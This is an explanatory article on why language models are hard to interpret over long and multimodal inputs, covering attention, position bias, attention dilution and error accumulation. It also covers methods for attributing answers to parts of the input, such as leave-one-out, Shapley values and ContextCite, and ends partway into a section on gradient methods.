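# Why language models are hard to explain when they reason over long inputs or combine text with images

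## How models take in long and mixed inputs, and what it means to explain them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything that comes before it. The leading models of 2026 accept inputs as long as several novels, take images (and in some cases sound and video) along with text, and write out their reasoning before they answer. Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the research field that tries to establish why a given input led to a given output. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) divides the field's history into four periods. In the first, before 2010, small structured datasets suited models such as decision trees, which a person could follow rule by rule. In the latest, from 2022, the models are generative language models, and outsiders often cannot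 inspect their workings directly.

The longer the input, the more possible causes an explanation has to consider. If a model is given a million pieces of input, any of them could have influenced each word it writes. The words it has already written and the billions of numbers inside it are possible causes too.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A model processes its input as tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts the average for its Gemini models at about four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page that describes the Gemma 4 family, lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for these models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation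 on these vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 60 of them in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. At each position in the input the model holds one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this at position i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

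xᵢ ← xᵢ + feedforward(xᵢ)

Only the attention step moves information between positions; the feedforward step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, its final value is a sum of contributions from each component of each layer, and much of the work on tracing computation starts from that fact. These contributions are not independent, because what a later layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

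Several attention heads run in parallel within each attention step. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is then

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i

where d is the length of the key vector. In words: the head scores each earlier position by how well its key matches the current query, makes all the scores positive by taking exponentials, and divides by their total so that the weights add up to one. This last operation is the softmax. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If three positions have scores of 4, 2 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent.

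The sum stops at i because language models apply a causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. The weights also sum to 1, so each position's weight tends to shrink as the input grows. If one position scores 10 and all the others score 0, it gets about 96 per cent of the weight when there are a thousand others and about 2 per cent when there are a million. Training can counteract this by driving the scores further apart, so we can't predict from this arithmetic alone how a particular model behaves.

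Attention weights show where a head copied from, but they don't fully explain what the model did, because they don't show what the head copied or whether the copy made any difference. The value vector may be close to zero, or a later layer may cancel what the head added. Explanation is harder still when layers differ in how far back they can attend. Gemma 4 mixes full-attention layers with layers in which each position can reach back only 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the model's size. A fact 100,000 tokens back can therefore get to the end of the input in one step only through a full-attention layer.

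The numbers in the residual stream are unlabeled, so researchers interpret them by looking for features, which are directions or units in the model's activations that seem to represent one concept. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, a study of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that take both images and text. They used five example images to train a linear classifier that predicts whether an image patch belongs to the foreground object, based on the vector for that patch. The classifier consists of a direction and a threshold, and the further the vector points in that direction, the more confident the classification. "Foreground" is the researchers' name for the direction, which may also respond to things they never tested.

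### The context window, and the model's own writing in it

A model's context is everything it can read when it produces the next token, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that fit. In November 2026 the leading models usually had windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four models in its current line-up, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, with up to 128,000 tokens of output; the older Claude Opus 4.1 had a window of 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a window of up to a million tokens, shared between input and output, and accepts audio and video as well as text and images, according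 to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, which cites Google's documentation. The medium-sized open models in the Gemma 4 family have windows of up to 256,000 tokens.

A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's ratio. This figure is a limit on how much can go in, and it doesn't measure how well a model uses inputs of that length.

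A language model adds each token it produces to its context and uses that context to produce the next one, so users supply only part of the input. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning (its chain of thought) becomes part of the input to the answer. Models now normally reason this way. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 always reason to some degree, and GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort. The answer then depends partly on the user's documents and partly on what the model wrote about them. If the model misreads a figure early in its reasoning, the error can determine the answer several thousand tokens later, even though the correct figure is still in the documents.

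The context can also lose text between turns of a conversation. Google DeepMind instructs developers who use Gemma 4 to delete the reasoning from earlier turns before the user's next message and keep only the final responses, except when the model is in the middle of using a tool. A later answer may therefore rest on an earlier conclusion after the reasoning behind it has been deleted, and someone who has only the visible conversation could not find that reasoning there.

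### Two ways of admitting images

In the older and still very common arrangement, a separate network called a vision encoder processes the image first. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and runs its own attention over the vectors without a causal mask, so every patch can draw on every other. A projector, usually a single linear layer, then maps the resulting vectors into the space the language model uses for text tokens, and the language model handles them like any other tokens. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, the encoder accounts for about 550 million parameters. The developer chooses how many tokens each image gets, from 70 to 1,120, and Google DeepMind recommends the higher settings for reading small print.

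Some visual detail can be lost before an image reaches the language model. Liu and colleagues compared the original version of SigLIP, a widely used vision encoder, with the version inside LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which the developers had trained further together with the language model. They measured the second version after the projector, where the language model receives the encoder's output. The original did better on all six tests. In one, which asked for matching points in pairs of images, it got 41.6 per cent of the points right against 36.9 per cent. The language model's layers then refined what they received, and their best internal vectors did better than the original encoder on three of the six tests but still did worse on the other three. An analysis confined to the language model can't show where the missing detail was lost. The result covers one small open model. Outsiders can't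 repeat the comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the companies behind them don't give access to the models' internal vectors.

The alternative is to train one model from the start on all modalities, or kinds of input, such as text, images, audio and video. *Gemini: a family of highly capable multimodal models*, Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes them as "multimodal from the beginning". Google trained them on text interleaved with images, audio and video, and they could produce images as well as read them. Developers now call this "natively multimodal". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* applies the term to the Gemma 4 architectures, although most of those models have a separate vision encoder. Only the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders, and it passes raw image patches and sound waveforms through light linear layers directly into the language model.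 It is therefore safest to read "natively multimodal" as a description of how a model was trained, not of which components it has. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary document for that model, also uses the term, but this doesn't show whether the model has a separate encoder.

Under either arrangement the causal mask makes the order of the input matter. If the image comes before the question, the language model computes the image's vectors without any influence from the question, and the text that follows looks up what it needs from them. Liu and colleagues found that putting a text prompt in front of the image instead changed those vectors and improved them on three visual tasks. Google DeepMind's advice for Gemma 4 is to put images before the text and audio after it. A developer who follows it gets image vectors that can't depend on the question and audio vectors that can.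 (At which layers text and image information then mix is an experimental question in its own right.)

### Three questions an explanation can answer

The question "Why did the model say that?" has at least three answers, and much confusion comes from giving one to someone who wanted another. Suppose a bank gives a model a 300-page loan file of letters and scanned payslips, and asks whether the applicant meets a rule that requires an income of 2,000 euros a month. The model writes a page of reasoning and answers no.

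The bank might want to know which parts of the file mattered, such as the March payslip on page 212 and the paragraph that states the rule. Assigning responsibility to parts of the input is called attribution. The most direct method is to remove a part and see whether the output changes. This works on any model that accepts a modified input, without looking inside the model.

A researcher might instead ask which internal steps produced the output. The answer is then a set of components, such as an attention head that copied the figure 1,900 from the payslip's image tokens to the end of the input, and a feature that responds when an amount falls short of a requirement. Finding these components requires access to the model's activations, so with closed models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do it.

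The applicant is likely to get the third kind of explanation, the model's stated reasons, either in the page of reasoning or in a reply to a follow-up question. This kind is easy to produce and read, and it requires no special access to the model. But it is also output from the same system, and its causes may or may not be the causes of the refusal.

Surveys often sort methods differently. Sun and colleagues divide them by stage, into explanation of the data before training, explanation built into the model, and explanation after the fact. This helps organise the literature, but it separates methods used to answer the same question. For example, people use both attention maps and Grad-CAM++ to highlight the region of an image that mattered, but the scheme counts attention maps as built into the model and Grad-CAM++ as after the fact.

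Answering one of the three questions rarely answers the others. Liu and colleagues found that, for a third of the questions about artistic style in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the language model's internal vectors contained the correct information but its output did not. An investigator who found the right answer in those vectors would know what information the model held, but could easily be wrong to assume that the model had used it.

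### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

An explanation's faithfulness, plausibility and completeness vary independently. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the causes of the model's output, plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, and completeness is how much of the causal process it covers.

In the loan case, the model writes that it refused because the March payslip shows 1,900 euros, which is under the limit. Any loan officer would find that plausible. Suppose somebody changes the payslip to show 2,500 euros and runs the file again. If the model still refuses but gives another reason, we have reason to doubt that the payslip drove the first refusal. If the model now approves the loan, the explanation was faithful on this point. It would still be incomplete if deleting a letter on page 40 about an old unpaid debt also flipped the answer and the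 model's reasoning never mentioned the letter. A list of 5,000 features with a measured effect for each might be faithful and nearly complete, but the loan officer would learn nothing from it.

Plausibility, faithfulness and completeness each need a different kind of test. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but their ratings can't establish that it is faithful. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the model's internals in a way that should alter the output if the explanation is right. Even these tests can mislead. If a tax form elsewhere in the file repeats the 1,900 figure, editing the payslip alone may not change the output even though the model relied on it. This problem is not rare, because long files repeat a lot of information. Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires estimating what the explanation left out.

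### What counts as unexplained behaviour

A model's behaviour is unexplained when investigators cannot identify its causes well enough to predict how the output would change if the input changed. A satisfying story about the behaviour may not allow such predictions. Explanation is a matter of degree, because an investigator may be able to predict the effects of some changes to the input but not others. It also depends on who is investigating and what access they have, so a developer may have an explanation that an outsider lacks.

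Random behaviour is a separate matter. A model asked twice to name a character in a story may offer Anna the first time and Marta the second because its tokens are sampled at random. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a setting that draws each token from at most the 64 most probable candidates. We may understand the probabilities well even though chance determines which name is drawn.

Unwanted behaviour can still have a clear explanation. For example, a model may misread the small print of a scanned contract because the developer allotted the image only 70 tokens. We know the cause, so we can predict that the error will go away at 1,120 tokens.

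Some behaviour is surprising only because of what the observer expected. For example, a user asks a question in English about a long bundle of documents and gets a reply in Portuguese. A colleague then finds an instruction on page 180 to respond in Portuguese. When the colleague removes it, the replies come back in English, so the instruction explains the behaviour.

The model's answer on the loan file can meet this definition. Suppose the model answers no, but after someone swaps two annexes that have nothing to do with income, it answers yes on every run. Some other swaps also flip the answer and some don't, and no one can predict which by studying the file. A correct and welcome answer can also meet the definition. If the applicant earns too little, the model's refusal is right, but the bank may still not know whether the model based it on the payslip or the applicant's postcode.

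## How behaviour changes with the length and order of the input

The example of the loan file, where swapping two irrelevant annexes flipped the answer, was invented, but researchers have measured similar effects. A model may use a fact at one place in its input and ignore the same fact at another. Adding irrelevant text around a passage may lower the model's accuracy even when it can still find the passage, and adding more examples to the context may shift its behaviour. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these effects, but a mechanism explains an effect only to the extent that it predicts the results of untested cases.

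### The same fact in different places

Position bias is a model's tendency to rely more on some parts of its input because of where they appear, regardless of their content. The best-known description is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, which found that models retrieved information less accurately from the middle of the input than from the beginning or the end, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. Merely shuffling the examples in a prompt can also make a model's results much worse, according to work cited in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

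*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) connects position bias to attention. When models had to return the value for a given key from a list of 50 key-value pairs, their attention weights varied with position in a pattern that closely matched their accuracy. Some channels (individual entries) of the residual stream vector also rose or fell steadily with a token's position, and the researchers traced part of the bias to these channels.

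*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models struggle to find the last few items in a list by position.

### Longer inputs, with the needed passage in plain view

A model might do badly on a long input because it can't find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. They took short problems that models usually solve from tests of school mathematics, exam knowledge and programming. They also used a task of summing three variables from a list of 50. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

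When researchers padded exam questions with essays to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a stated window of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space. They then masked the filler so that no attention head could read it. The model could now read only the text of the short problem, but the question was 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Llama's score on variable sums still fell from 97 to 47 per cent, and its score on programming fell from 57.3 to 7.3 per cent. Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost between 7.9 and 34 points depending on the task.

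Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm. This is a fair description, but length could do harm in more than one way. Masked tokens don't enter the softmax sum, so they can't take attention away from the evidence, and the most obvious possible cause is the greater distance between the evidence and the question. In another version of the experiment, the blank space came first and the evidence stood right next to the question. The distance stayed the same, but the softmax sum included the blank tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral. The two declines may have different causes.

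Three closed models of the time held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 point on exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Du and colleagues did not test recitation on the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the evidence for perfect retrieval covers only the two small models.

### What the models of 2026 do

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard set of long-input tasks from 2024. The paper also tested GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth, a newer test in which a model has to keep track of many items in a document. GPT-5.4 began to do worse beyond about 40,000 tokens, although its context window holds a million.

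*ATLAS* (2026) tests 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lose roughly the same number of points each time the length doubles. Beyond that, their results diverge. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lose only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, whereas the open model GLM-4.7 falls from 30.1 at 128,000 to 7.0 at 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5 loses 12 points over that same doubling, a drop that extrapolating from Opus 4.6's more gradual decline would not have predicted.

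The difficulty of the task can matter as much as the length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and makes them harder. Frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, do well on several of the baseline versions, but their scores collapse on the harder ones. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), a test built on a logic programming language, difficulty and length increase together. GPT-5.5 stays accurate up to a reasoning depth of 16 and declines at depths of 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 drops sharply between 14 and 16 and is near chance at 22. The inputs were well within both models' context windows, but the test can't separate the effect of deeper reasoning from the effect of more text.

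The most recent figures show less decline. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over real-world graphs (networks of linked items) placed among irrelevant text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored consistently low, between 38 and 44 per cent at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71, 64 and 60 per cent at the same lengths. Neither change is statistically significant, though Gemini's 11-point drop may well be real and the sample too small to confirm it. The type of irrelevant text (essays, code or Wikipedia articles) made no clear difference.

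These numbers may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, since two successive versions of Claude Opus differed considerably in *ATLAS*. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same problem at several levels of truncation, to separate the effect of length from the loss of needed information. Such comparisons are harder with closed models like Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which don't allow a temperature of zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness from sampling. An outsider who sees an answer change therefore has to run the comparison many times to know whether the edit to the input caused it.

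### Examples that accumulate in the context

A model can learn a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A window of a million tokens can hold thousands of examples. Each may shift the answer a little, so there may be no single example that caused it.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found that how strongly a model follows the examples in its input depends partly on its training. They trained very small models, with 0.3 to 7.5 million parameters, on simple tasks with different numbers of examples in the context, then gave them examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. In a task that requires flipping bits, for instance, the wrong examples left each bit unchanged. Models trained with more examples in the context were more easily misled on bit and string operations. The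 number of examples made no difference on arithmetic modulo 10, and it mattered on a letter-shifting cipher only at the longest context.

The researchers propose that a model comes to depend on examples when using them is simpler than storing the rule in its weights. That would explain the differences between tasks. But they tested each model with the same number of examples as in training, so the experiment doesn't show how a single trained model's behaviour changes as a user adds more.

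Documents have a similar effect in larger models. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and they varied how many were relevant. Training with more relevant documents made the models better when the test documents supported the right answer. It made them worse when there were no documents, and more likely to answer wrongly when the documents supported a wrong answer. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same misleading letter in a loan file because of training data that the bank never sees.

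In models of 20 to 750 million parameters, all trained on the same amount of text from books, scores on questions asked without supporting documents peaked at a training window of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the best window could well be different at commercial scale.

### Causal masking and position encoding

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) narrows the architectural causes of position bias to two, the causal mask and the position encoding, because the feedforward step and most other components process a document the same way wherever it appears in the input. The position encoding adjusts attention scores so that heads can take account of order. ALiBi, a simple encoding, subtracts a penalty of m from the score for each token of distance. The more common RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by angles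 that grow with position, so that the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

The causal mask favours early tokens, and the advantage builds up over the layers. With three tokens and a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position the mask allows, each token supplies a third of the last position's vector after one layer. The second layer averages the vectors produced by the first. The first of these contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third has equal parts of all three, so the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the last position become 61, 28 and 11 per cent. Wu and colleagues prove that for attention alone, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows.

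Position encoding pulls towards recent tokens. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x positions back, after t layers, is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) counts the routes by which information can travel that distance in the available layers. The influence peaks at x* = t / (eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.1 and 60 layers, the peak lies about 570 tokens back; with 30 layers it lies about 285 back. Added depth therefore shifts influence towards the start of the input.

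This curve has a single peak, so it can't produce a U by itself. When Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up labels in lists of eight items, the U appeared if the training data put the answer first or last, but not if the answer was equally likely to be in any position. The U therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

Real models don't collapse onto the first token as the theorem predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to the residual stream, which the theorem leaves out. They describe the flow of information through a layer as

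R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights, I is the identity matrix (every position keeps its own content) and λ is the share due to attention, which they measure from the sizes of the vectors. A smaller λ favours recent tokens. Collapse onto the first token then depends on the sum of λ over all layers: if it stays finite however many layers there are, later tokens keep some influence.

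Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives a predicted influence for every position, often in the shape of a U. The researchers compared these predictions with how strongly the output of real models responded to small changes in each token. They tested 30 combinations of model and text collection, using models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. The average error was 0.09, against 0.62 for attention alone, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 puts all the influence at the wrong end. For the ALiBi models, the calculation ignores the content of the text. The main tests used only 256 tokens, and further tests used 2,048. The tests measured influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how this translates into the lost accuracy that *Lost in the Middle* described.

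### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, typically the first token, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax contributes to this because it gives some weight to every position a token can attend to, so the first token stays connected to every later one and its influence can build up layer by layer. Wu and colleagues point to experiments in which replacing softmax with a function that can output zero weakened the sinks.

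The theory also fits two odder observations. In models whose layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, the attention sink stays on the first token of the input and doesn't move to the start of each window. In models where all tokens can attend to a fixed prefix, every prefix token becomes a sink. Other researchers had already reported both patterns, so they support the theory but don't test it on a new prediction. In an attention map, heavy attention to the start of a document may therefore have nothing to do with its content.

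### Dilution of attention

Dilution is the shrinking of a relevant token's share of attention as the input grows. Suppose the token scores 8 above all its competitors, which have equal scores. Its weight among n tokens is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1), where e⁸ ≈ 2,981

Suppose one token's attention score is 8 higher than the scores of all the other tokens, which are equal. The softmax gives that token 2,981 / 3,980 of the attention, or about 75 per cent, when the input has 1,000 tokens, but only 2,981 / 102,980, or about 3 per cent, when it has 100,000. To keep 75 per cent in the longer input, the token's score would have to be 12.6 higher than the others. The required difference grows by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length.

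Real models counteract this by learning larger leads in training and by using short-reach layers like Gemma 4's. Some heads, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying from distant passages. The tokens competing for attention are also far from equal in practice. *Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in small open reasoning models, heads in the same layer largely share a limited set of important tokens, along with the most recent ones. When most layers could read only such a set, the models did as well as before on a set of competition mathematics problems, even with up to 87.5 per cent of the tokens left out.

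Dilution should therefore do the most harm when many tokens look almost as relevant as the right one. For example, a loan file with 40 payslips is harder than one with a single payslip and 40 pages of terms and conditions. To predict the effect on a particular input, an investigator needs the scores in the relevant attention heads, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Small errors that add up

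Some long tasks are simple at every step, and models still fail them. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose a formula for such tasks with only two adjustable parameters. They imagine an ideal small transformer that always solves the task and treat the real model as a slightly inaccurate copy of it. The inaccuracies make the model pay some attention to irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors accumulate. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token. If the errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the task's length c, the probability of a fully correct answer is

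a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise per token, q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function.

For q = 1, the formula reduces to the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 1/(c√r) of zero. On a task that starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by one given number and adds another, the best fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro was r ≈ 0.000057 and q ≈ 1. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of 99 per cent for 50 steps, 81 per cent for 100 and 49 per cent for 200. When accuracy holds steady and then falls steeply, the model can seem to have suddenly lost an ability, even though the noise per token never changed. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to this noise, because accuracy collapsed even when the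 prompt spelled out the algorithm. Other researchers had interpreted the collapse as a breakdown of reasoning.

The formula fitted well in most of the tests, which covered eight tasks, three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and about 200,000 prompts. It overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists and failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, and the formula then fitted Pro as well. They also reasoned that labelling the digits would help a model attend to the right ones. When they had Flash multiply numbers written as polynomials, which label each digit with its place, Flash did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

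The study never measured attention errors inside a model, so the formula's good fit doesn't show that they cause the curve. Noise from another source might produce the same curve. A version of the formula in which errors accumulate independently, and so more slowly, fitted about equally well. The two parameters have to be estimated separately for each model and prompt, so the formula can predict accuracy at untested lengths of a task already measured, but not on a new task. It was built for repetitive tasks that use a small set of symbols.

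### Which failures investigators can predict

Position bias is one long-context failure with a known mechanism, which can predict new cases at least for how much influence tokens have. When Herasimchyk and colleagues rescaled the output of the attention step in six models, their calculation correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards early or recent tokens in all 24 comparisons.

Long inputs can lower a model's performance even when it retrieves the evidence perfectly. If shorter inputs are easier, the model should do better when it first copies out the evidence and then solves the problem from the copy alone. Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral on the mathematics problems, and with 26,250 tokens of filler its score rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. But working from the copy removes both the distance to the evidence and the competing tokens, so we can't tell from the improvement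 which of them caused the decline.

The sudden drops in *ATLAS* have been described but not explained. No one could have predicted from the mechanisms above that Claude Opus 4.5 would lose 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

Even the successful predictions are about averages. A profile computed over a thousand texts can show that the middle of the input tends to have less influence, but the bank can't use it to determine whether this model overlooked the payslip on page 212 of this file.

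## Finding which parts of a long input caused an answer

To learn whether the model used the payslip on page 212, the bank has to attribute this one answer to parts of the file. In the task defined by *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an investigator divides the context into sources, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. An attribution method then gives each source a score, which should reflect how much the model's response would change if that source were missing.

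Such a score measures how much a part of the input caused the answer, not whether it supports the answer. If the model refuses because it misreads 2,900 euros on the payslip as 1,900, the payslip should score highly even though it doesn't justify the refusal. If the refusal came from something the model learned in training, no part of the file should score highly.

Most methods that remove text measure how much the removal changes the probability of the model's original response. They give the model the altered context followed by that response, and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens. The model doesn't have to write a new response. If the original response has a probability of 0.9 with the whole file and 0.2 without the payslip, removing the payslip lowered it by 0.7.

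### Leaving out one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, does exactly this for each passage in turn:

sᵢ = p(response | all passages) − p(response | all passages except i)

One method is to run the model on the whole file, then again with each passage removed in turn, and see which removals change the answer. This takes n + 1 runs for a file of n passages, and the result is easy to understand. The method fails when passages repeat the same information, because the model can still find it elsewhere after one passage is removed.

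Suppose the payslip and a tax form both give the applicant's income as 1,900 euros. The model refuses with probability 1 if the input contains at least one of them and with probability 0 if it contains neither. Removing the payslip leaves the tax form, so the payslip's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. The tax form's score is also 0, even though removing both would reverse the answer.

An investigator can also show the model each passage alone. The payslip and the tax form now get 1 each. But this test fails when the model has to combine passages. If the model needs both the payslip and the paragraph that states the income rule to refuse, neither passage leads to a refusal alone, so both get 0. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how each test fails and discusses the Shapley value as a remedy.

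### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a file, it adds the passages one at a time in some order and records how much the probability of the response rises as each one arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

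where the sum runs over every subset S of the other passages, |S| is the number of passages in S, and v(S) is the probability of the response when the model sees only S.

The payslip can be added to two subsets, the empty set and the set containing only the tax form, each with weight 0!·1!/2! = ½. Adding it to the empty set raises the probability from 0 to 1, while adding it to the tax form leaves the probability unchanged. The payslip's value is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½, and the tax form's is the same. Irrelevant passages elsewhere in the file get 0 and don't affect these shares.

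| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Each passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values in the last row of the table give two passages half the credit each, whether they duplicate each other or are both needed for the answer. That division is sensible, but deleting one passage changes nothing in the first case and reverses the answer in the second, so the bank can't predict the effect of editing the file from Shapley values alone. Adding leave-one-out scores would let the bank tell the two cases apart.

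The other problem is computing time. An exact calculation needs v for every subset, and n passages have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten passages take 1,024 runs of the model. Twenty take 1,048,576 runs, or about twelve days at one second each, and thirty take 34 years. For a 300-page file with one passage per page, the number of runs has 91 digits.

In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a few random orders of the passages. Each order still takes about one model run per passage, and the estimates are noisy when there are few orders.

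### Fitting a simple model to random removals

An approach that needs less computation removes many passages at once, at random, and then works out which ones mattered. LIME, a general method for explaining machine-learning models, alters an input many times and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is simple enough to read and imitates the complex model near that one input. ContextCite applies this idea to a language model's context.

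It works like this. The investigator splits the context into d sources, usually sentences, and keeps the question and the original response fixed. For each trial, every source stays or goes with equal probability, which gives a list v of ones and zeros. The model reads what remains, and the investigator computes f(v), the probability of the original response. Because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, and a straight-line fit can, ContextCite converts it to log-odds:

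g(v) = log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]

After n trials, it looks for a constant b and weights w₁, …, w_d that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ over trials of [ g(v) − b − (w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d) ]² + λ( |w₁| + … + |w_d| )

The first part penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. This technique, the LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the explanation. A weight of 3 means the surrogate predicts that keeping the source multiplies the odds of the response by about 20.

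The penalty allows fewer trials than there are sources, provided only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few usually did in the summaries and answers they examined. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. After 32 trials, the surrogate predicted the effect of further random removals well. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

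Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that need several documents, and news articles to summarise. They used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. In another, they checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 trials, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning.

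Repetition also harms ContextCite, though less abruptly than leave-one-out. Suppose we fit the surrogate to the probabilities themselves, without the penalty. In the payslip example, the refusal has probability 1 when the payslip is present and averages ½ when it is absent, because the tax form is there half the time. The payslip's weight is the difference, ½, which equals its Shapley value. But if m passages state the same fact, each one's weight falls to 1/2^(m−1), while its Shapley value falls only to 1/m. With ten copies, the weight is 0.002 and the Shapley value is 0.1. All ten copies would be missing in only one trial out of 1,024 on average, so an investigator who ran 64 trials would probably never see the answer change.

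### Gradients and attention weights

Gradient methods score input tokens without removing any of them. They calculate how quickly the response's probability would change with a small change to each token's vector, and use the size of that rate as the token's score. Scoring the whole input takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

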